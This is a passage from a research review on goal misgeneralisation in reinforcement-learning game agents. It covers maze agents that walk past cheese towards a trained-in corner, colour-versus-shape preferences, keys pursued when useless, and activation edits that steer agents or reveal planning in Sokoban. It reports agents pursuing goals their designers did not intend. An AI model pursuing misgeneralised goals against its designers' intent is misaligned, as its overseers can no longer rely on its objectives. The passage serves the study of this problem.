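But the evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weak. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate, and leaving out straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. When the researchers repeated the regression on 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, the weight on straight-line distance was zero or slightly positive in four of them. In an earlier blog post of the same title, Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) present the effect as one of their main results, but in the comments they report that including straight-line distance did not help in some regressions on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues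 say they are confident about the effect of path distance and more cautious about that of straight-line distance.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more. Turner and colleagues give an example of two mazes. In one, the agent detours four squares to pick up cheese on its way to the top right. In the other, the cheese is only two squares off the route but farther from the corner, and the agent walks past it.

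Mini and colleagues infer from the regression that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts, since a random choice would be unpredictable. The regression alone doesn't establish this, because the distance between the cheese and the corner also measures how far a maze departs from the training mazes. An agent whose only target was the cheese might get worse at finding routes the farther the cheese lay from its usual region. It would then miss distant cheese more often, and the regression would produce the same negative weight. Determining whether the agent has a second target or just gets worse at finding routes requires looking inside the network.

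### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called channels, which keep the rough layout of the picture, so the top right of each grid corresponds to the top right of the screen. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 values, or 32,768 activations.

Mini and colleagues looked at these channels while moving the cheese around a maze. In 11 of the 128, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese, most clearly in channel 55. Information about the cheese's location is therefore present at the network's halfway point. This counts against a simple form of capability loss, in which the network fails to detect cheese outside the usual region. To test whether the later layers use this information, the researchers had to change the activations.

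The researchers used a method called resampling. They first run the network on a second maze and record the values of the 11 channels. Then they run it on the original maze, overwrite those channels with the recorded values, and leave the other 117 unchanged. The remaining layers finish the computation, and the researchers check which action is most likely. If the 11 channels affect behaviour only through the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour, no matter how different the walls are. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese in its own maze had moved.

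Across 200 mazes, overwriting the channels with values from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. We shouldn't expect the first figure to be close to 100%, because the new position often calls for the same turn as the old one, or is somewhere the agent would have ignored the cheese anyway. The second figure would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must also carry some information about other features of the maze.

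A second measure gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and, as a control, also resampled 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels overwritten | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, the position of the cheese matters only for the cheese-tracking channels. But the effect is modest, and even with the cheese in the same place, overwriting these channels disturbs the policy more than overwriting the others. Mini and colleagues admit that this result is weaker than they would expect if their account were entirely accurate. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, and that the average hides large changes at a few important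 squares. The second explanation is reasonable because most squares in a maze are in corridors, where the sensible move is the same whatever the target, so the decision-square figures are the better test.

When the copied values came from a maze with the cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to the location they encoded, but when the cheese had been in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top right instead. It treated the encoded cheese as it treats real cheese, ignoring it when it was far from the training region.

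### Steering the agent with one number

The researchers then edited the network directly, without using the second maze. They picked a square of the maze and set the activation at the corresponding grid position in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The activation at the cheese is usually around 0.6, so this signal was far stronger than any the network produces on its own. In many mazes, the agent then ignored the real cheese and walked to the chosen area, although the researchers had changed only one of the 32,768 activations.

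To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and asked how likely the agent was to walk directly from the start to each square. A direct walk of t steps passes through squares s₀, s₁ and so on, with the correct action aᵢ at each. They took the geometric mean of the probabilities of those actions:

P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Taking the t-th root keeps long routes from scoring low just because they are long. An agent that chooses the correct action with probability 0.9 at each of 20 steps scores 0.9, although it has only about a 12% chance of completing the route without a mistake.

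In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares. Editing all 11 channels at once, each with a smaller value of +1.0, raised the average to 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square worked even better. The researchers conclude that the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

The edits work less well the farther the target is from the agent's usual route between the start and the top-right corner. In the comments under the blog post, one of the authors guessed that the agent could be sent to the top-left corner of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time, but he said he hadn't run the statistics.

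This limit has two possible explanations. The agent may never have learned to find routes to the bottom right of a large maze, because training never rewarded it for going there. Or it can find such routes, but something else in the network draws it towards the top right and outweighs the edit. One measurement favours the second explanation. When Mini and colleagues divided the score with the edit by the score without it, the ratio stayed above 1 at every distance from the usual path. The edit made even remote squares more likely destinations, though their likelihood was very low to begin with.

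### Why adding and subtracting have unequal effects

Another type of intervention changes the whole layer. The researchers run the network twice on the same maze with the agent at the starting square, once with the cheese and once without it. They subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a list of 32,768 differences, which they call a cheese vector. They can then subtract this vector from the activations at every later step, or add it to them.

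At the starting square, subtracting the vector leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the agent is bound to act as if there were none. At any other square this isn't guaranteed, because the vector doesn't match the agent's new position. Still, over 100 mazes, subtracting it reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent mostly went towards the top right. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the policy incoherent.

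Adding the vector changed almost nothing. If it represented how strongly the cheese attracts the agent, adding it should have made the agent pursue the cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that the vector instead encodes the presence of cheese at a particular spot. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, while adding it to a maze with visible cheese would repeat information the network already has.

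If this explanation is right, subtracting the vector should have the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The researchers found that it often did, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze should also work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, whatever the walls look like. The vector did transfer if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

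Subtracting the cheese vector damages the agent's perception and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The agent then walks competently past the cheese towards the top right, as the network does when it detects no cheese. The immediate cause is the loss of perception, but an observer who didn't know about the damage would probably conclude from the path that the agent had the wrong goal.

Mini and colleagues computed a top-right vector by editing a maze so that the agent could reach a square farther up in the top right, then subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner. Turner, who first described the vector in a separate post, found that it worked in a range of mazes. When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, the agent ignored the cheese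 and went to the corner.

Subtracting the top-right vector, however, did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that the network represents some priority for going to the top right and that adding the vector raises it, but this alone doesn't explain why subtracting the vector fails to lower it. The reasoning about the cheese vector may apply here in reverse. The top-right vector encodes the difference that an open path to the far corner makes, and the original maze has no such path, so subtraction may have nothing to remove. If so, the agent's general tendency to move towards the top right must come mainly from elsewhere in the network.

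### Signals for "up" and "right"

A later analysis of the same network found a likely source in the last convolutional layer, before the layers that choose the action. It first compared two mazes that differed in the position of a single wall. The first step towards the cheese was up in one maze and right in the other. The total activation of channel 121 was 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Across random mazes with the cheese in the training region, when this total was above 30, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. Channel 73 indicated "right" in the same way, and other channels corresponded to "left" and "down".

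These signals can't come from a fixed preference for going up and right, since moving one wall switched the "up" signal off. The network's next step depends at least partly on where the walls are. In this respect it seems to differ from the CoinRun agent.

With the cheese outside the training region, the signals stayed strong in many mazes but often pointed the wrong way. In large mazes where the agent was at the decision square and the signal for "right" was strong, the agent went right about 98% of the time, just as it did with the cheese in its usual region. But going right now led to the cheese in only about a third of these mazes, and to the corner in about two-thirds. The final layers were still turning the signal into a move as they had in training, but something earlier in the network made the signal follow the route to the corner instead of the route to the cheese. One weakness of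 this comparison is that decision squares are usually closer to the cheese in the training-like mazes, and the analysis did not correct for that.

An experiment then tested whether the misplaced signal hurt the agent's performance. In 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the original agent found the cheese about 40% of the time. With channel 121 set to zero throughout, the success rate was 52%. Only the altered agent succeeded in about 16% of the mazes, and only the original did in 3.5%.

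With a channel set to zero, the agent reached the cheese in some mazes where the original agent had failed. This is some of the best evidence against capability loss in the maze agent, because setting a channel to zero is very unlikely to give a network a new ability to find routes. The agent must already have been able to solve those mazes, but the push upwards had overridden that ability. The altered agent still missed nearly half of the cheeses, though. Other channels may have kept pushing it the wrong way, or it may have been unable to find those routes.

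### Runs that end in neither place

Some runs end neither at the cheese nor at the corner. Mini and colleagues mention these runs in a footnote, and two of their illustrations show examples. In one maze, the agent goes to the cheese if it is nearby and otherwise follows a path towards the top right, but stops short of the corner. In the maze that illustrates the top-right vector, it settles towards the bottom right. Turner and colleagues write that they at first dismissed such cases as exceptions because they had expected to find two goals, the cheese and the top right.

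The regression can't help explain these runs because it records only whether the agent reached the cheese. A run that ends at the corner and a run that ends halfway there count as the same outcome.

An agent without memory settles where its most likely moves keep returning it to the same neighbouring squares or run it into a wall. Staying there gives it no information that would make it try something else. All three explanations can account for this, but each must also account for other evidence.

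Heuristic navigation most directly explains why the agent stops short of the corner. In a maze without loops, the only route to the top-right corner may first lead a long way left. An agent that always reduced its straight-line distance to the corner would not take that route and would stay where it was. But the training mazes were full of such dead ends, and the agent got past them to reach the cheese, which it could not have done with a simple distance rule. The agent may still take account of the walls when there is cheese at the end of the route and use a cruder rule when there isn't. A direct test would check whether the agent stops at the squares from which every open move leads farther from the corner.

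Goal misgeneralisation explains these runs less well. An agent that competently sought the corner would reach it. If the learned target were the whole 5-by-5 region, the agent could stop as soon as it entered, which would explain why it sometimes stops a few squares short of the corner, but not why it settles well below the region. Turner and colleagues respond that the agent's goals are richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right". That may be true, but if we add a new goal for every place where the agent stops, goals can explain any behaviour, which is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes.

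The third explanation is that the agent lacks the skill for the last part of the route. Every training maze had cheese in the top-right region, so the network never had to find its way to an empty corner. Adding the top-right vector tests this explanation. In the maze where the agent had settled towards the bottom right, adding the vector sent it to the extreme top right. The rest of the network produced the correct moves for the stretch the agent had not been completing, with no further training.

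Correcting the map gave the planner in the pocket information it lacked, but the vector more likely strengthens a general pull towards the corner. The vector comes from a maze with an open path to the top right, so it could carry information about that route. But it often works in other mazes, where that route is of no use.

The agent therefore seems able to finish these routes, and it seems to stop because the pull that brought it most of the way gets too weak or other pulls cancel it. In training, the pull of the cheese took over at about that point. This explanation is closer to heuristic navigation than to either of the others, although the signals the agent follows reflect the walls much better than "reduce the distance to the goal" does. The evidence for it comes from a handful of illustrated mazes, and nobody has shown that all the stranded runs have the same cause.

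### A motive or a belief

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, each active in certain contexts. This is what shard theory predicts. It holds that training gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than a single objective that it pursues everywhere. Each shard is strongest in situations like those in which it earned reward. The agent earned reward only for reaching cheese near the corner, so cheese should attract it most there, and it does.

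Turner and colleagues add that shards should consist of smaller parts that researchers can manipulate separately. They point to channels 55 and 42, which both track the cheese but have different effects when edited. A strong value in channel 55 can draw the agent to many parts of a maze, while channel 42 seems to work only in certain areas.

A commenter on their post uses the 5-by-5 training region to argue against a common view of goal misgeneralisation, that several goals would each earn full reward in training and the network happens to learn one of them. The goal "go to the top-right region" does not earn full reward, because it doesn't specify what the agent should do when it gets there. The network learned both a tendency to go there and a tendency to go to nearby cheese, and only the combination earned full reward. Someone replying to the comment questions whether anyone holds the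 view it criticises. They argue that if training put reward first and used simplicity only to break ties, it would nearly always produce a network that memorised every training maze, which nobody predicts.

The argument about the region is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than shard theory's. It shows that the policy has at least two tendencies that diverged in the test, but not that these tendencies are goals. For CoinRun, the useful sign of a goal was that the agent finds another way when the usual one fails. That test isn't possible in these mazes because they have no loops. Only one route leads to the target, and a new wall across it would put the target out of reach.

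Another commenter questions what the channels represent. Turner and colleagues describe channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation", but the commenter suggests it could encode a belief about where the cheese is. The channel changes when the cheese moves, and moving the cheese should change the agent's model of the maze, not its goals.

One author replies that "motivation" is shorthand for the whole chain of computation that draws the agent to the cheese, including a channel that sets the location. He expects any motive to break down into parts that are not motives on their own. Another author points out that several channels encode the same location, and that each seems to start a computation that favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. A single belief about the cheese wouldn't need so many copies with such different effects.

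The experiments fit the commenter's interpretation better. Overwriting the channels, setting one value to +5.5 and subtracting the cheese vector all change where the network registers cheese, or whether it registers any, but not how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese in a given place. Only adding the cheese vector might have changed that, and it had almost no effect. The second author may still be right, but showing it would require tracing what the later layers do with each channel, which Turner and colleagues say they don't yet deeply understand.

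The distinction affects where we locate the failure. If channel 55 encodes a belief about where the cheese is, that belief is correct even when the agent walks past the cheese, because the channel follows the cheese. The failure must then arise between the middle of the network, where the cheese's location is available, and the last convolutional layer, where the direction signals already point to the corner.

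It also matters for control. The commenter argues that editing beliefs would be an unreliable way to steer a more capable agent, because the same false belief could lead to very different actions depending on the agent's plans. The first author agrees and says he is more interested in how such motives form than in using them to steer agents.

A third commenter proposes a way to find where perception ends in the network. Subtracting the cheese from the image's pixels would work, since it just erases the cheese. The subtraction should also work in later layers that are still decoding the image. The first layer where it stops working would be where the network begins to choose its moves.

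## Agents that must choose between unfamiliar objects

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun and the cheese in Maze without changing how either object looked. In another Maze test, they changed the object itself. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so it couldn't reliably reach the line by heading for a particular corner or in a particular direction. They then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead of the yellow line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

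The agent could not tell from training whether its goal was to reach yellow objects or lines. Its choice of the yellow gem is goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted it to reach lines. The agent still found its way through the mazes, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, so the main question is why it headed for one object and not the other.

### A yellow line in three colour channels

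Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original test was weaker evidence for a colour preference than it seemed. The software shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which leaves a square only two or three pixels wide in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so in many mazes the agent couldn't see the red line. They add that the agent may have learned a routine, such as following the left-hand wall, to find goals it couldn't detect. This would be a navigation heuristic, although the test was meant to study goals.

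The researchers built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes and clearly visible objects in pure colours. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

They measured skill and preference separately. For skill, they counted the steps an agent took to reach either object, which averaged 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. For preference, they counted which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object also stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching one object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

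The researchers trained the first 100 agents on a yellow line in the same way, except for the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went to the gem and navigated as well as before, though several had no preference. Many agents chose the line when it was green instead of red, and some lost part of their ability to navigate when it was blue.

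The likely reason is how a computer stores colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has a high value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one, so a network can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green grid, and training doesn't favour either. On a black background, a network that relies on the green grid can't detect a red line, so it goes to the gem.

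To check this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line fairly well, accounting for 56% of the variation.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour or shape comes mostly from this arbitrary choice of channel. But a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent that uses only that grid and still picks the line must also be responding to shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only one grid contains the line, and expected no goal misgeneralisation. Given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again split roughly evenly, which the researchers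 say they can't explain.

Some random seeds also produced rare exceptions. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating very well. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single-channel colour. Langosco and colleagues had seen the preference for the gem in several training runs, so their result didn't depend on one seed. But it didn't show that agents that behaved alike could be using different colour channels. That difference appeared only when the line was changed to green.

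Some apparent preferences in these tests may be errors of perception. Agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time, which is more often than even a full preference should produce. They seem to have been avoiding the other line, which the researchers suggest they may have mistaken for a wall.

### Twenty-four objects, two at a time

Brown and Young (2026), whose reward scheme was the example at the start, extend the test to many more objects and to agents that train on two goals in turn. Each square in their 8-by-8 mazes has a 20% chance of being a wall, and they discard any maze with an open square the agent can't reach. The agent and the objects start on random open squares.

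Every training goal combined one of three colours (red, blue or black) with one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Some agents trained on a single goal. Others trained on one goal and then continued on a second, and in some cases the training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that wasn't the goal. Each of the 298 agents was trained with a single seed. The tests added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent made 100 attempts at each pair, and reaching neither object in time counted as a third outcome.

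The researchers summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Every object gets a score V, and the predicted probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A 200-point lead, for example, means a 76% chance. Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor with a score of zero, so the agent is more likely to miss an object with a negative score than to reach it.

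To test the scores, Brown and Young fitted them on three-quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. So most agents rank unfamiliar objects in a fairly consistent order, whether they plan a route to their favourite or just step towards whichever object triggers the strongest response.

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but the influence varied widely between shapes. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of any colour or shape, and agents trained on black goals relied on the shape instead.

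The two-stage agents kept part of their first goal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

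The agents' ability to navigate seems to have carried over between stages. Performance often dropped when the goal changed but quickly recovered. For some agents it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. Under Shah and colleagues' retraining test, these agents had kept the skill and needed only a new target.

### Why colour won in one study and shape in the other

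Brown and Young attribute the stronger influence of shape to their convolutional network, because earlier research had found that such networks classify images more by shape than by colour. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent that preferred the yellow gem also had a convolutional network.

The size of the objects on the screen probably matters more. In the largest mazes of the gem test, a visible object was one to four coloured pixels, which leaves almost no shape to detect. In Brown and Young's mazes, each object fills a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The first layer of their network processes patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which are large enough to contain much of a cross.

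But agents also preferred the gem to the red line in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, where squares were about 13 pixels wide and the shapes were visible. There, the result depended on the line's colour. A red line gives the network only half of the colour signal it learned from a yellow one, with nothing in the grid of green pixel values. An agent that relied on that grid couldn't detect the red line, so it wasn't weighing colour against shape.

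We can't tell from these studies whether trained agents generally prefer colour or shape. Even Brown and Young's agents preferred the cross to red but red to the diamond. A direct test would train the same network on both sets of pictures and vary object size, colour and background one at a time.

### Predicting preferences from training

Elo scores describe an agent's preferences after someone has tested it. Brown and Young also wanted to predict those preferences from the goals the agent had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, called latent variables because nobody measures them directly. It then simulates how training would change those numbers.

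A list φ describes each object, with one entry for each of the ten colours and shapes. The latent variables form a second list, w. A table of numbers S, the saliency matrix, connects the two, and the object's value is

v = φ · Sw.

If the maze contains one object, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability p = e^v / (1 + e^v). If it contains two, the chances of reaching the first, the second and neither are in the ratio e^(v₁) : e^(v₂) : 1.

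Simulated training adjusts w to increase the objective

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term is the probability of reaching the training goal. The second is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain, and τ sets how much it counts. Without the entropy term, J would always increase with v, and the value of the goal would grow without limit. With it, the slope of J with respect to w is

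(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ,

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The slope reaches zero when v = 1/τ, and training stops there. A second stage starts from the values of w that the first stage produced.

In an invented example with three features (red, cross and diamond), suppose that S multiplies each latent variable by a fixed number, 2 for the cross and 1 for the other two, and that τ is 0.5. All the latent variables start at zero, so v = 0 and p = 0.5. The first goal is a red cross, and the slope is 0.25 for red and 0.5 for the cross. After we add the slope to w once, red contributes 0.25 to the goal's value and the cross contributes 1. The value is now 1.25, and p has risen to 0.78. Repeating the update brings the value to 1/τ, which is 2, with 1.6 from the cross and 0.4 from red. The cross contributes four times as much as red because a feature with twice the saliency has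 a latent variable that grows twice as fast and is multiplied by twice as much.

If the agent now trains on a red diamond, that goal already has a value of 0.4 because it is red. Training adds the remaining 1.6, split equally between red and diamond. The cross keeps its value because the second stage has no crosses.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
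| Red cross, one update | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Red cross, complete | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The last two rows reproduce what Brown and Young found in real agents. The first goal persists, the shared colour gains value, and the new shape gains less than it would have without the earlier training. The cross is also worth twice as much when it comes first in training. The model predicts that the agent in the fourth row would usually return to its old goal. A red cross is worth 2.8 to it and a red diamond 2.0, so in a maze with both, it would reach the cross 66% of the time, the diamond 30% and neither 4%. As in CoinRun, a preference can survive because nothing in training removes it.

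The real saliency matrix also has entries that connect different features, so training on one can change the value of another. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles and lowers that of rings. The model has 57 adjustable numbers, including τ and the starting value of the latent variables. Brown and Young fitted them to the choices of all 298 agents together. They measured the error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted chances of the three outcomes match the observed ones exactly.

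| Prediction method | Adjustable numbers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0 | 0.368 |
| Latent policy gradients, last goal only | 57 | 0.204 |
| Latent policy gradients, no links between features | 12 | 0.177 |
| Latent policy gradients, order of goals ignored | 57 | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients, full version | 57 | 0.151 |
| Separate value for every agent and object | 7,152 | 0.092 |

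The full version closes nearly four-fifths of the gap between guessing and the last row, which is fitted directly to each agent's choices and so isn't a real prediction. It did almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting, with an error of 0.153. When fitted only to agents with one goal, it still predicted the two-stage agents much better than guessing did, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378. It also correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs that weren't near-ties, close to the accuracy of the Elo scores, even though those use the agent's own choices in other pairs.

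Leaving out the first goal makes the predictions much worse, so earlier training clearly matters. But the version that ignores whether a goal came first or second predicts almost as well on average as the full version, and Brown and Young accept that order explains only a small part of the variation.

The experiments also covered only one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. They used one seed per agent, which is a weakness because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found opposite preferences in agents that differed only in their seed. Brown and Young reply that their many similar training histories partly make up for this. Their argument holds for averages, such as how strongly a cross attracts agents, but is much weaker for claims about a single agent.

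The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Giving each object its own value fits the data better than giving each feature its own value (0.092 compared with 0.125), although some of that improvement would come from having more parameters. Because the researchers inferred the latent variables from behaviour, a good fit doesn't show that the network contains anything like them.

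### What "neither" can reveal

Capability loss should, in principle, show up in the third outcome, because an agent that can no longer find routes would run out of time more often. But so would an agent that ignores both objects or keeps turning back and forth between them, and the count doesn't distinguish between these causes.

All 276 pairs of objects appear in mazes from the same generator, so an agent that has lost its ability to get round walls should do badly with every pair, including those that contain its training goal. If it reliably reaches the training goal but misses two unfamiliar objects, its route-finding is probably intact. The overall results are closer to the case where route-finding is intact, since the agents' Elo scores were below zero for most objects and higher for objects with features from training.

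That still leaves two possible explanations for an attempt that ends at neither object. The agent may detect a green circle but not have it as a target, and so have no tendency to approach it, or the failure may be one of perception, in which its network does not register the circle as an object at all. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents may have failed in perception when they took a blue line for a wall.

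The count can also miss a loss of capability, because in the 5-by-5 mazes even an agent moving at random usually reached an object before time ran out. An agent that reaches an object after wandering for 150 steps counts as having chosen it, just like one that walks straight there in six. Comparing the number of steps with the shortest route would separate these cases, and the path would show whether an agent that reached neither object had set off towards one.

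Latent policy gradients also cannot distinguish weak preferences from poor navigation, because the model represents both on one scale. The fitted τ is 0.698, so simulated training stops when the goal's value is 1.43. The model then gives the agent an 81% chance of reaching a goal that is alone in the maze. Brown and Young interpret this as agents that are moderately effective at achieving their goals, but the 19% chance of failure could come from either weak preferences or poor navigation.

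### Switching the target with one number

We can separate the target from the skill more directly by changing one inside the network without changing the other. A later experiment did this in Heist, a Procgen game in which the player must steal a gem from a maze. As *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, locks in up to three colours block the way to the gem, and the player opens each with a key of the same colour. Collected keys appear in the top right corner of the screen.

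Agents that needed keys in training can keep pursuing them even when the keys are useless. Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist into their own version of Keys and Chests, with twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the pictures at the top of the screen that showed the keys it already had. An agent heading for those pictures moves in a consistent direction but never arrives. This failure has little to do with its skill at finding routes, because the agent is treating pictures of keys as keys. A language model in a grid world, discussed later, is also drawn to a useless key.

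In the later experiment, the agent had a small network with five convolutional layers. It trained on the original Heist, where it had to collect the blue key, then the green key, then the red key, and finally the gem. The test maze had no locks and four arms, each holding one of these objects. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

The experimenters then added the same constant to every activation in one layer. In a late convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time. Changing that layer made the agent go to the gem at most 3% of the time, but adding a constant to the first layer raised this to 50%. With the most extreme constants, the agent more often collected nothing, though it still usually reached an object.

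A single number can do this because the network tracks the agent's progress through the level of activation. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese, but this network mostly uses the same channels for every object and varies how active they are. Strongly negative values mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. Each time it collects an object, the values around that object rise towards zero. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start of an attempt to −0.8 by the end. Adding a constant raises all the values at once, so at the start of the game the later layers receive values like those that normally occur when the agent already has the blue key, and the agent goes for the green one. The experimenters are less sure why subtracting a constant makes the agent go for the red key.

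A second intervention tested this explanation using activation values that occur in normal play. The experimenters set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, without changing the maze, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When they moved the objects around, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, whichever object was there. The signal therefore marks places to visit more than it identifies objects.

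This counts strongly against capability loss as the reason the agent goes for a useless key. Without retraining, the same network could walk to the green key, and in many attempts to the red key or the gem, once its activations pointed there. It is weaker evidence about heuristic navigation, because an agent in a maze with four open arms only needs to pick an arm and follow it. The test shows that the agent can still make simple movements toward a new target, but not whether it could find a difficult route there. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one network, and a constant as large as 4.8 may redirect the agent by a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

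## Game agents examined for planning: Sokoban and Craftax

The Heist test did not show whether the agent could work out a difficult route, which is where heuristic navigation and capability loss differ. Researchers have looked for planning or goals inside agents that play two other games, Sokoban and Craftax. Both agents learned by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning they were given no model of the game and no procedure for searching through future moves.

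In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The player loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

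The agent's network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three convolutional layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The layers keep a memory, laid out like the grid, and carry it over to the next step, so this agent, unlike the maze agent, can continue a computation from one move to the next.

### Planned moves on every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations at its own square in one layer and had 160 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have worked out a route by itself. Probes of the same kind trained on the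 raw observation of the level did far worse, so the network must have computed something about its future moves that isn't plain from the level itself.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained similar probes on their own DRC agent and could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, which is longer than the median solution in the training levels (30 steps).

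An agent with fixed habits is predictable even if it doesn't plan, so Bush and colleagues also require that the agent evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does. Their evidence of evaluation comes from watching plans change. In one level, the agent first plans to push a box to a target by the shortest route, down a corridor. But the box would block the corridor, and the agent couldn't reach the side it needs to push from next. Within a few ticks, the agent switches to a longer route that works. The researchers show five such examples, all in levels they designed by hand, so these don't show how often the agent corrects a bad plan.

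### How a plan grows and turns back

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found they could read the plan without probes. Many of the network's channels each correspond to one direction. High activation at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Of the 96 channels, 59 carry parts of the route this way, and the researchers call these path channels. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

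The network builds a route by first marking a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Its convolutional filters then copy each mark to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, until the two parts meet. The filters that extend a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so a route normally turns only when it can't continue straight. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

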